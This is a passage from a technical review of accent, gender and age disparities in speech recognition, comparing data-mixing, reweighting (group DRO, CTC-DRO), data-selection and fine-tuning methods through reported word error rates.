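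Chance is a simpler explanation, because each mix has only one reported result and differs from the next in its readers and books as well as its proportion of women. When Ginjala and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, 78% of the random seed's effect on the ethnicity gap remained. The order of the recordings probably accounts for much of that effect, and every new mix changes the order.

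Fine-tuning on audiobooks lowered women's WER by at least 2.1 points in all 11 mixes, but men had a higher WER than with the original Whisper in 6 of them. The results do not show that 70% is an ideal proportion.

An earlier experiment with a better design, *Don't Speak Too Fast* (Meng, Chou and colleagues, 2021), drew three random 100-hour training sets from LibriSpeech for most of the gender mixes it tested, and trained two kinds of speech model on them without transcripts. Models trained only on men or only on women usually did worst. When the models did less well on women's voices, replacing 10% to 20% of the men's speech with women's closed the accuracy gap. The models were tested on identifying speech sounds, speakers and emotions, but WER was not measured, so the result may not carry over to a full recogniser. The result suggests that the first few hours from a missing group help most,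 as the formula from Rolf and colleagues predicts.

### More speech or more speakers

If a group has few recordings, they probably also come from few people. In *Some voices are too common*, Maison and Estève (2023) tried to separate the number of recordings from the number of speakers, using the French part of Common Voice. Volunteers can record as many sentences as they like. One person had supplied 7% of the recordings in the training data, and ten people had supplied a quarter.

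The researchers fine-tuned a large version of wav2vec 2.0 on different sets of 50,000 recordings, with each set totaling about 71 hours. The reference sets were random samples. Other sets contained a single age group, gender or type of accent, or a deliberate mixture.

Training only on a group's own speech did not help that group as expected. People aged 50 and over had a WER of 13.4% when the model was trained on the random samples and 14.5% when it was trained only on recordings from their own age group. But the random samples contained about 5,275 speakers and the older group's set only 510, so the difference may be due to the number of speakers rather than their age.

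Mixing the ages didn't help either, as it raised WER for every age group. Lin and colleagues cite this study as an example of rebalancing that narrows age gaps. The gap between the worst- and best-served age groups did narrow, from 2.7 to 2.3 points, but only because WER rose less for the youngest speakers, the worst-served group (0.5 points), than for the others.

For accent, several of the sets have the same number of speakers, which makes the test fairer. Maison and Estève compared the accent of France with all other French accents.

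| Training set | Speakers | WER, accent of France | WER, other accents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent of France only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 |
| Half and half | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% | 4.6 |
| Other accents only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.6 |
| Random sample | About 5,275 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 4.8 |
| Equal shares of every group | 1,079 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 4.1 |

The results for the three sets of 432 speakers matched what the weighted loss predicts. Moving from only the accent of France to an even mixture lowered WER for other accents by 1.5 points and raised it for the accent of France by 0.6. By the same calculation as for Amazon, overall accuracy would improve if speakers with other accents produced more than about 29% of the words. Moving from the even mixture to only other accents lowered WER for those accents by just another 0.4 points and raised it for the accent of France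 by another 0.6. The gain may have been limited because the researchers had too few recordings with other accents and had to use some more than once.

The gender results follow the same pattern. With 598 speakers in each training set, switching from only men to only women lowered women's WER from 17.7% to 16.9% and raised men's from 14.7% to 15.3%.

The random samples beat all three small accent sets for both groups of speakers, although they contained relatively little speech with other accents. More speakers also helped when the number of recordings stayed the same. A set of 50,000 recordings with all 6,756 speakers in the training data lowered the overall WER from 13.7% to 13.4%, and increasing the number of speakers to 9,500 lowered it to 13.3%. Every demographic group improved. Maison and Estève advise developers to maximise the number of speakers instead of demographic diversity.

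Maison and Estève's results suggest that having many speakers and having a balanced mix are both useful. The set with equal shares of every group did as well as the random samples on average across the groups, with a fifth as many speakers, and it had the lowest WER for other accents. They note that its advantages over the random samples were not statistically significant. The natural next step would be to test a collection with both many speakers and a balanced mix.

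### When the mix makes no difference

Outside speech recognition, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked why a group's share of the training data affects its accuracy only in some cases. They fine-tuned classifiers of medical images and online comments on datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and averaged the results of nine runs. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had been fine-tuned on images from older people. But on photographs of skin, a model fine-tuned without images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on that source.

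The distance between groups in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning was a better predictor of which groups would benefit than the usual explanations. If the model already represents two groups similarly, training on examples from one will also help it recognize speech from the other. Rarity in the original training data and poor recognition by the original model did not predict who would benefit, and groups with either disadvantage often gained nothing from a larger share of the training data.

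If the finding by Alloula and colleagues holds for speech, giving an accent a larger share of the training data would help most when the recogniser represents that accent very differently from the standard one. Engineers could measure this difference before paying for new recordings. But Alloula and colleagues tested models that choose between two answers, while a recogniser produces a whole sentence, so the idea still needs to be tested on speech.

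### More data for everyone

Most of these experiments kept the size of the training set fixed, but a developer with enough money can add data for everyone. Veliche and colleagues tested two Meta models on Fair-Speech, the second trained on far more speech than the first, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of adding data. The table gives the gap between the worst- and best-served groups for each trait, in points and as a percentage of the worst group's WER.

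| Trait | Gap, less data (points) | Gap, more data (points) | Relative gap, less data | Relative gap, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.9 | 1.4 | 43.1% | 26.6% |
| Gender | 5.3 | 1.9 | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Ethnicity | 7.9 | 1.6 | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Income | 3.1 | 1.9 | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Native or non-native | 2.0 | 0.1 | 21.2% | 1.1% |

Word error rate (WER) fell for every group. Every gap narrowed in percentage points, and only the income gap widened in relative terms. WER fell from 14.2% to 4.9% for Black speakers and from 7.7% to 5.1% for Hispanic speakers, who replaced Black speakers as the ethnic group with the highest WER.

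More data may not explain all of the improvement, since the second model also had nearly six times as many parameters, 290 million instead of 50 million. Veliche and colleagues' results for Whisper suggest that model size matters. OpenAI trained the small and large-v2 versions on the same collection of recordings, although it used random masks only for the larger one. The larger model had a lower WER for every group, and its relative gaps were smaller for age, gender, ethnicity and income.

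Veliche and colleagues report one exception, in which the relative gap between native and non-native speakers grew from 41.0% to 46.8% with the larger Whisper. But their error rates for the two groups give a relative gap of 38.1% for the larger model, so this gap narrowed too.

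## How should the weights or the extra recordings be chosen?

Engineers who resample or reweight with fixed ratios must decide in advance how much each group should count. They can instead let training give more weight to groups with high losses, or try to select the new recordings that would most help the worst-served speakers. Adjusting the weights during training has worked when the groups speak different languages, but with accents, most of the improvement has come from ordinary fine-tuning on accented speech. Careful selection has produced larger improvements from small transcription budgets, although several of the tests used very few speakers or did not concern accents.

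### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

Instead of the average loss over all recordings, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. After each batch, the small set of recordings that the model processes in one step, the software updates the weights:

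q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σₕ qₕ × exp(η × Lₕ).

L_g is the loss of group g, and η sets how fast the weights change. The software then adjusts the model to lower the weighted sum of the losses, as it would with fixed weights.

For example, suppose groups A and B start with equal weights and η is 0.5. In the first step, A's loss is 1 and B's is 2. A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.82 and B's to 0.5 × e^1 ≈ 1.36. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62. Training now favours B, so by the second step B's loss might have fallen to 1.6 and A's risen to 1.1.

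| | Loss, A | Loss, B | New weight, A | New weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Step 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

B's weight keeps growing as long as B's loss is higher than A's, even if the difference is shrinking. If B's loss stayed one unit higher, A's weight would fall below 1% after ten steps, and the model would effectively stop training on A.

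### Why speech breaks the simple version

This approach is less reasonable for speech, where a higher loss often means only that the recordings are longer, not that recognition is worse. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem for connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common way of training recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0. The CTC loss is −log P(transcript | audio), where P is the total probability of all the ways to line up the transcript with the audio. If we ignore the alignments, a model that gives every correct letter a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 1 on a ten-letter transcript and about 10.5 on a hundred-letter one, although it is equally good at both.

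In one test, group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because it had many long recordings, even though Spanish was among the languages the model recognised best. Dividing the loss by the length of the recording did not solve the problem. Some groups also have a higher loss than others however long training lasts, for instance because of noise, and group DRO keeps adding weight to them even when their loss cannot fall any further.

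CTC-DRO changes two things. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of speech from a single group, so the losses cover similar amounts of audio, and the weights change only after every group has had at least one batch. The update also becomes

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α)) / (the sum of the same expression over all groups).

Dividing by q_g + α means that a group with a large weight gains less weight from the same loss. If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where q_g + α is proportional to L_g. With losses of 1 and 2 and α at 0.1, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7, whereas group DRO would move all the weight to the second group.

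The groups in the experiments were languages, not accents. Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training speech per language. The table gives the character error rates for XLS-R.

| Language set | Worst language, ordinary | Worst, group DRO | Worst, CTC-DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Average, CTC-DRO |
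|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |

In 14 comparisons, covering both models and including four further tests with more training data, CTC-DRO always lowered the worst language's error rate, by up to 47.1% in relative terms, and lowered the average in 13. Plain group DRO raised the worst language's rate in 7 and the average in all 14. CTC-DRO needed both the equal batches and the new update. On the fifth set, XLS-R's worst error rate was 115.2% without the equal batches and 194.2% without the new update.

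Bartelds and colleagues repeated the runs for the two sets with the smallest gains, using four other seeds, and the larger improvements appeared again. It is less clear what the results mean for accents, because languages differ in their words and writing systems as well as their sounds, and these models also had to identify the language. Accents of one language differ less, so the gains may be smaller. But the problem with length would still arise if, for example, the recordings of one accent were long interviews and those of another were short commands.

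### Ordinary fine-tuning as the comparison to beat

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, applied group DRO to 26 accent groups in EdAcc, the collection of video calls. They fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper and two of SeamlessM4T, a speech and translation model from Meta, by training small sets of added weights called adapters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three alternatives:

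- **Group DRO** minimises the loss of the accent with the highest loss.
- **Spectral decoupling** adds a penalty on the squares of the model's raw output scores, which discourages overconfident predictions.
- **Invariant risk minimisation** adds a penalty if rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss for some groups of recordings. The penalty is zero when one scale is best for every group.

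Their own proposal adds all of these together:

L = L_ordinary + 0.06 × L_decoupling + L_DRO + 0.01 × L_invariance.

The first table gives the average WER over the 26 accents.

| Average WER | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.1% |
| Whisper medium | 61.1% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 28.2% |
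| Whisper small | 67.8% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 30.3% |
| Whisper base | 65.5% | 38.7% | 44.3% | 48.9% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
| Whisper tiny | 96.0% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Seamless large | 65.3% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 32.8% | 27.1% |
| Seamless medium | 67.2% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 36.3% | 29.0% |

The second gives the gap between the worst- and best-served accents, in points.

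| Gap | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 114.0 | 30.1 | 37.6 | 31.5 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 92.6 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 35.3 |
| Whisper small | 120.5 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| Whisper base | 103.6 | 47.9 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Whisper tiny | 124.0 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 57.8 |
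| Seamless large | 52.7 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 48.6 | 37.6 |
| Seamless medium | 42.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 48.7 | 29.0 |

Fine-tuning Whisper large with the combined objective reduced its average WER by 34.2 points, or 58.7% in relative terms. The resulting WER was only 9.7% lower in relative terms than with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 31.6 points of the reduction, so most of the gain came from training on accented conversations rather than from the fairness terms.

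The combined objective gave a lower average WER than ordinary fine-tuning for all seven models, but it narrowed the gap for only three, Whisper medium and the two Seamless models. It widened the gap for the other four Whisper models by 0.7 to 11.9 points. On Whisper, each fairness objective used alone raised the average WER for every model size. Only group DRO on the base model narrowed the gap, and it raised the average WER by 5.6 points. The separate objectives did much better on Seamless. On the large version, spectral decoupling gave a lower average WER and a smaller gap than the combined objective.

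The pretrained figures also make the improvement look larger than it probably is. Sanabria and colleagues tested Whisper on EdAcc without fine-tuning and found a WER of 19.7%, lower than any average in the first table. They counted every word equally instead of averaging over accents, which may explain part of the difference. But a gap of 114 points means that at least one accent had a WER above 100%, so the recogniser must have inserted many words that nobody said. Fine-tuning may have stopped it from producing runaway text, a fault that has little to do with accent.

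The gaps are also unreliable because they are based on few speakers. Each part of EdAcc has about 30 two-person conversations, so a test on one part would average between two and three speakers per accent. One person with a bad microphone could determine the worst-served group's WER. Swain and colleagues report no repeated runs. They found that WER differed by nearly 20 points between Romanian and Italian speakers, whose first languages are closely related.

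Ordinary fine-tuning is not always safe either. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* reports that fine-tuning Whisper on learners' English lowered the average WER but widened the disparities and worsened results for learners at lower levels. In the INTapt experiment, which tested learned prompts, fine-tuning on non-native speech nearly tripled the WER on LibriSpeech. Swain and colleagues do not report results on standard speech.

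*On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition* (Swain, van Zee and Søgaard, 2024) compared fine-tuning methods across genders and languages. In that comparison, adapter fusion, which combines several adapters in one model, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and equality.

### Finding speech that resembles an accent

If fine-tuning on the right speech matters so much, it is worth asking how to find that speech cheaply. Transcription is expensive, and a large pool of recordings may have no accent labels. Kothawade, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *DITTO*, start with 20 untranscribed recordings of the accent they want to improve. Software summarises the sound of every recording in 39 numbers and calculates the similarity s between each recording in the pool and each of the 20 examples. It then looks for the selection S that gives the highest score against the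 target examples T:

score = Σ_(i in T) max_(j in S) s_ij + Σ_(j in S) max_(i in T) s_ij.

The first sum is high if every example has a close match in the selection, which encourages variety. The second is high if every selected recording resembles at least one example. The software repeatedly adds the recording that raises the score most, until it has used up the transcription budget. People then transcribe the selection, and engineers fine-tune the recogniser on it.

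Kothawade and colleagues tested this on a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, with a budget of 20.5 minutes of speech and three seeds. The table gives their results on L2-ARCTIC.

| Target accent | Before | Random selection | DITTO | Share of DITTO's selection with the target accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 24.3% | 23.1% | 20.8% | 98.7% |
| Chinese | 30.7% | 28.3% | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 18.1% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 92.9% |
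| Korean | 19.1% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 98.9% |
| Spanish | 23.4% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 99.6% |
| Vietnamese | 37.0% | 33.7% | 31.6% | 100% |

Lowering WER for Chinese speakers by 5.1 points took 17 minutes of speech with DITTO and 80 minutes with random selection. But the random recordings were split equally among six accents, so only about 13 of the 80 minutes were Chinese-accented. Both methods therefore used a similar amount of speech in the right accent, which suggests that DITTO needed less speech overall because it found that accent without labels, not because it picked especially useful recordings within it. Anyone who already has accent labels could probably get most of the benefit by randomly choosing recordings with the right label.

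The method may also have matched people instead of accents, because a 39-number average of a person's audio reflects their voice and microphone as well as their pronunciation. The same four speakers per accent supplied the examples, the pool and the test set, and in a second collection, of Indian English, each accent had only one speaker. A pool with thousands of unfamiliar speakers would be a harder test.

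DITTO can also target two accents at once. It divided the budget almost equally between Assamese and Malayalam speakers, but it failed with Manipuri, whose speaker had the highest WER in the collection, at 53.1%. When Kothawade and colleagues targeted Manipuri and Rajasthani together, only 2.7% of the selection was Manipuri, and that speaker's WER fell to 47.2%, compared with 42.5% after random selection. The Manipuri recordings resembled one another less, so adding them raised the score less. A selection rule based on similarity can therefore choose too few recordings from the speakers who most need help, so engineers should check each accent's share before paying for transcripts.

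### Collecting speech from the worst subgroups

DITTO requires engineers to know which accent to target. *Prioritizing Data Acquisition For End-to-End Speech Model Improvement* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the combinations of recorded traits, such as "men aged 41 to 65 who speak quickly", for which accuracy is furthest below average. Engineers then add recordings that fit the worst combinations and retrain the model.

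They tested this on models that identify the command in a spoken request. On an English collection, adding all 4,606 available recordings raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.4%, while adding only the 226 from the two worst subgroups raised it to 96.6%. The worst subgroup's shortfall from average accuracy shrank from 70 points to 41 with the 226 recordings and to 53 with all 4,606.

Identifying one of 31 commands is much easier than transcribing free speech. *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, a later paper by Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), includes transcription. A small network first learns to predict which recordings the recogniser will get wrong, using the recogniser's confidence, its internal representations, and simple measures such as speaking rate. It is then trained to predict whether a recording belongs to one of the subgroups the recogniser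 handles worst. This lets it pick recordings from new speakers without knowing their age, gender or other traits.

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Whisper on 83,211 LibriSpeech recordings, set aside another 20,803, and compared ways of choosing 6,912 of those to add. The results are averages over three runs.

| Recordings added | Overall WER | WER, two worst subgroups |
|---|---|---|
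| None | 8.05% | 25.91% |
| Random | 7.96% | 25.02% |
| Those the recogniser got wrong | 7.28% | 24.17% |
| Those it would probably get wrong, by prediction | 7.70% | 14.86% |
| Worst subgroups, by prediction | 7.25% | 12.33% |
| Worst subgroups, by recorded traits | 7.22% | 12.51% |
| All 20,803 | 6.31% | 17.46% |

Choosing the extra recordings by prediction worked as well as choosing them by recorded traits. With five target subgroups and 12,026 added recordings, prediction gave nearly the same overall WER as the full set (6.32% against 6.31%) and a lower WER on the worst subgroups (9.33% against 12.24%).

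Adding all the recordings left the worst subgroups 5 points worse off than adding only the selected ones, which is surprising because the full set includes the selected recordings. Their share of the training data fell only from 7.7% to 6.6%, a small change for such a difference. But the pattern appeared in both experiments, and *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) again found that targeting the worst subgroups worked better than clustering, random or error-based selection. The same team carried out all three studies, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

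The subgroups in LibriSpeech were defined by speaking rate, pauses, recording length and gender, not accent, so the results show that the approach can find speech that is hard to recognize, but not that it can find an accent that the recognizer handles poorly.

### Repeating what a first model got wrong

If no group labels exist, engineers can use a model's errors to choose the weights. Lin and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on the same data with those examples repeated several times. Groups with higher error rates therefore get more weight in the second model's training.

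Suppose group A supplies 90 of 100 recordings and group B supplies 10. The first model makes errors on 9 of group A's recordings and 6 of group B's. If each of these 15 recordings appears five times in the second round, group B has 34 of 160 recordings, and its share rises from 10% to 21%. Most of the repeated recordings still come from group A, because it is much larger.

The speech study that Lin and colleagues cite for this method is about emotion recognition. A speech recogniser's output is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so the method would need a threshold for choosing which recordings to repeat, such as a WER above 30%. Repetition would also give more weight to recordings with faulty reference transcripts, whose errors the model should not learn.

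The LibriSpeech experiment ran a related test, but added new recordings instead of repeating old ones. Adding recordings that the recogniser had got wrong lowered overall WER almost as much as targeting the worst subgroups, but lowered WER for those subgroups by only 1.7 points. Choosing recordings by predicted errors helped those subgroups far more, possibly because actual errors include many one-off mistakes, such as getting a rare name wrong, while a predictor can only pick up regular causes, such as fast speech.

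Lin and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Nallasamy and colleagues chose recordings to transcribe that both resembled the target accent and left the recogniser uncertain. They needed far less transcribed speech to reach the same WER than when they chose by uncertainty alone.

### Adapting without forgetting

All these methods can make recognition worse for everyone else if fine-tuning overwrites what the model knows about standard speech. Elastic weight consolidation limits this by making important parameters harder to change. Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*, trained Amazon's recogniser to minimise

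L = L_words + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i before adaptation. Fᵢ measures its importance for the general population by squaring the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. With λ at 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if its importance is 10, but only 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore change unimportant parameters with little penalty.

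The team divided customers into 126 regions by approximate longitude and latitude, choosing the boundaries that produced the largest differences in WER. They trained a model on 10,000 hours of randomly chosen speech and adapted it with 10,000 hours from the 35 regions with the highest WER. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch on the original data plus either those recordings or another 10,000 hours chosen at random. The table gives relative changes from the original model because the paper reports no absolute WERs.

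| Method | Highest regional WER | Lowest regional WER | Variance between regions | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −2.9% | −4.6% | −5.3% | −1.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −3.2% | −5.8% | −7.9% | −1.3% |
| From scratch, high-error regions added | −2.3% | +0.2% | −5.3% | −1.0% |
| From scratch, random speech added | −0.9% | −7.3% | −12.3% | −2.1% |

Elastic weight consolidation lowered the highest regional WER by 3.2% and also lowered the overall WER, by 1.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well. The test set had 125 hours for 126 regions, or about an hour each. If an hour contains 6,000 words and the worst region's WER is 15%, the two methods differ by about three errors in that region.

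The lowest regional WER also fell by a larger proportion than the highest. If those rates started at 5% and 15%, for example, the gap would narrow from 10 points to 9.8, but the ratio would rise from 3.0 to 3.1. Adding random speech reduced overall WER and the variance between regions the most, but it helped the region with the highest WER the least.

The experiment was a weak test of elastic weight consolidation because there was little forgetting to prevent. Trinh and colleagues point out that the original training data already included the high-error regions, and that they used a small learning rate, which limits how far the parameters can move. They also did not tune λ. The method might be more useful where ordinary fine-tuning does serious damage, as it did in the INTapt experiment.

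### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Recordings and transcripts | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and CTC-DRO | Group of every training recording | Transcribed speech from every group | Very little: one weight per group |
| Combined objective | Accent of every training recording | Transcribed speech from every accent | A search for the weights of the four terms |
| DITTO | None for the pool | 20 examples of the accent, an untranscribed pool, and transcripts of about 20 minutes | Similarity of each recording to the examples, then fine-tuning |
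| Worst subgroups, by recorded traits | Traits of existing and new speakers | Transcripts of the selected recordings | A search for subgroups, then retraining |
| Worst subgroups, by prediction | Traits of existing speakers only | Transcripts of the selected recordings | A small network that trains in minutes, then retraining |
| Repeating errors | None | Transcripts of the whole training set | A second full training run |
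| Elastic weight consolidation | Which speech comes from high-error regions | Transcribed speech from those regions | One importance value per parameter, then fine-tuning |

Methods that train without accent labels still need them for testing, because measuring whether recognition has improved for an accent requires knowing which speakers have it. A few hundred labelled speakers may be enough for a test set, and labelling them costs far less than labelling a training collection.

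Elastic weight consolidation is the only one of these methods designed for engineers who no longer have the original training data. Someone must still calculate its importance values from speech that represents the general population. A company that releases a recogniser could publish those values with it, so that a hospital or regional broadcaster could adapt the model to local accents with less risk of reducing accuracy for other users.

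## Do the gains reach accents absent from training?

An accent is unseen if it is absent from the recordings used to build a method. In experiments that report results for both seen and unseen accents, WER usually falls for unseen accents too, but often by a smaller proportion than for seen ones. The largest improvements have come from training on much more speech, even when none of it had the accents in the test.

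### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call an accent unseen whether it is absent from the recogniser's original training data (pretraining), its fine-tuning data, or the training data of an accent classifier. Each case supports a different conclusion.

*Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (Sameti and colleagues, 2025) describes its improvements as particularly strong on unseen accents, although in English the gains for those accents were no larger than for other accented speech. The accents may have been absent only from the classifier's training data, in which case the recogniser could still have learned them from the fine-tuning recordings.

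A lower WER on an accent absent from the fine-tuning data shows that adapting to some accents carries over to others. INTapt's learned prompts lowered WER for Spanish and Arabic speakers, whose accents were absent from its fine-tuning data. However, pretraining may have included an accent that fine-tuning did not, and fine-tuning may only have made better use of what the recogniser had already learned.

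An accent is new to the whole system only if it was also absent from pretraining, which outsiders can rarely establish for a large model. OpenAI has not released the recordings it used to train Whisper, so the evidence is indirect. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Whisper, given the title music of a Swiss broadcast, produced a credit for the company that subtitles Swiss public television. Nobody had spoken those words, so Whisper had probably learned them from Swiss programmes, and its training data probably included some Swiss German, even though it finds the dialect difficult.

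A recogniser may also have seen a test's sentences in training, even when the voices are new. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public text collection used to train language models. It contained nearly two-thirds of the sentences in LibriSpeech's validation and test sets, and nearly a third of those in the English part of Common Voice. They then trained language models with and without the leaked LibriSpeech books and built recognisers from them. Recognisers trained with the leak assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, but WER changed little. On the leaked part of LibriSpeech's harder test set, it averaged 6.97% with the leak and 6.85% without it over five runs. Leaked text would distort a comparison of accents mainly if it covered more of one accent's sentences than another's.

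### Holding out whole accents

A sound test removes every speaker of one accent from all the data the researchers control, including the data for any classifier or speech synthesiser. They apply the method, measure WER for the missing accent, and then repeat the experiment with a different accent held out. For each accent, they can calculate how much of the benefit carries over:

share carried over = (W₀ − W_without) / (W₀ − W_with).

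W₀ is the accent's WER before the intervention. W_without is its WER when the method uses recordings of other accents only, and W_with is its WER when the method also uses recordings of that accent. If WER starts at 30% and falls to 27% without recordings of the accent and to 24% with them, the method achieves half the reduction without them.

Rotating which accents are held out matters because accents differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble the training accents. With a single fixed division, a high WER for the unseen accents may only mean that they are harder to recognize. The total hours and number of speakers should stay the same in every round, or the effect of having less data will look like a failure to transfer. The recordings added for W_with must come from speakers who are not in the test set. Researchers also need to measure WER on standard speech in every round to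 see whether the new accents improved at its expense.

Most experiments use one fixed division of accents between training and testing. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) is a small exception, having fine-tuned Whisper separately on recordings from two regions of Scotland. The original model had a WER of 33.6% on one region and 22.2% on the other. Each fine-tuned model did best on its own region but also beat the original on the other one. Both did slightly worse than the original on a baseline set, where the original had a WER of 3.6%. The two regional collections came from public services, so the fine-tuned models may have benefited from a familiar setting as well as a related accent.

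Transfer is less reliable between distant accents. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of conversations about language-technology research, includes Indian, Australian and Chinese speakers. Smaller versions of Whisper made many more errors on Chinese speakers after tuning on only Indian or Australian speech. Tuning the medium version on a single accent lowered WER for all three accents. The large version did worst on Australian speech after being tuned on it, which suggests that vocabulary and conversational style, as well as accent, affected the results.

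### More people or more accents

A team with a fixed recording budget has to choose between more people, longer recordings from each person, and more accents. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, varied these three separately in English, Spanish and Mandarin. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of MMS, Meta's multilingual model.

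For English, the training speakers were Americans reading audiobooks, and the test speakers were one from each of the six non-native accents in L2-ARCTIC. For Spanish, the training speakers came from Mexico, and the test speakers had four regional accents of Spain. For Mandarin, the training speakers came from Anhui province and the test speakers from seven other parts of China. Each setting had three models, trained on different speakers where there were enough and with different random seeds where there were not.

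The total amount of speech is the same across each row of the table, so adding speakers means less speech from each. The figures are character error rates on unseen accents, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Language | Total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 minutes | 17.3% ± 0.3 | 15.9% ± 0.1 | 15.7% ± 0.1 |
| Spanish | 300 minutes | 7.8% ± 0.4 | 7.5% ± 0.1 | 7.2% ± 0.1 |
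| Mandarin | 150 minutes | 60.3% ± 5.8 | 51.6% ± 3.2 | 39.9% ± 1.9 |

More speakers lowered the error rate in all three languages. The improvements in English and Mandarin are much larger than the variation between runs, while the improvement in Spanish is only slightly larger than that variation. In Mandarin, ten people speaking for ten minutes each gave a lower error rate than five people speaking for half an hour each, even though the ten supplied a third less speech in total.

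Yong and colleagues trained on recordings of a single American. As they increased the recordings to as much as 40 hours, the error rate fell steadily on other American speakers and on FLEURS, Google's multilingual collection, but stayed near 20% on non-native accents. Training on a total of only five hours of speech from fifteen people lowered the error rate on non-native accents to 15.6%.

Yong and colleagues tested the effect of accents by replacing up to four speakers with people who had other accents, while keeping the number of speakers and the minutes per speaker fixed. As they added accents, the error rate fell and then rose in English and Spanish, but adding accents did not help in Mandarin. They conclude that accent coverage may matter less than developers think, and that a team should recruit more speakers first.

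The advice to recruit more people is well supported, but the experiment was a weak test of whether extra accents help. Only four of the 20 English speakers changed, and each new accent came from one person, so the voice and microphone changed along with the accent. The added English accents were Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand, while all the test accents were non-native. Adding Hindi speakers might help Korean speakers more than adding Canadians did.

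The result also fits Maison and Estève's finding that French speakers with less common accents benefited when those accents made up a larger share of the training data. Adding recordings of one accent to the training data can help people who have that accent without helping people whose accent is still absent.

Adding speakers may also add new words and recording conditions, because volunteer audiobook readers usually record different books with different microphones. This could account for some of the English improvement. The multi-speaker results cover only unseen accents, so they do not show whether the gap with familiar accents narrowed.

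All the training sets were small, with 20 hours of speech or less except in the single-speaker test, and every model started from MMS. Fine-tuning included none of the accents of the non-native speakers in the English test. But MMS had already been trained on more than a thousand languages, very probably including those speakers' first languages, so it had probably learned the sounds of those languages. Sun has proposed a larger comparison, with 20 hours of speech from 20, 80 or 200 people and 200 hours from 200 or 400. It would measure accuracy on new speakers, but some accents would have to be left out of training to extend the result on unseen accents.

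### The Common Voice accent split

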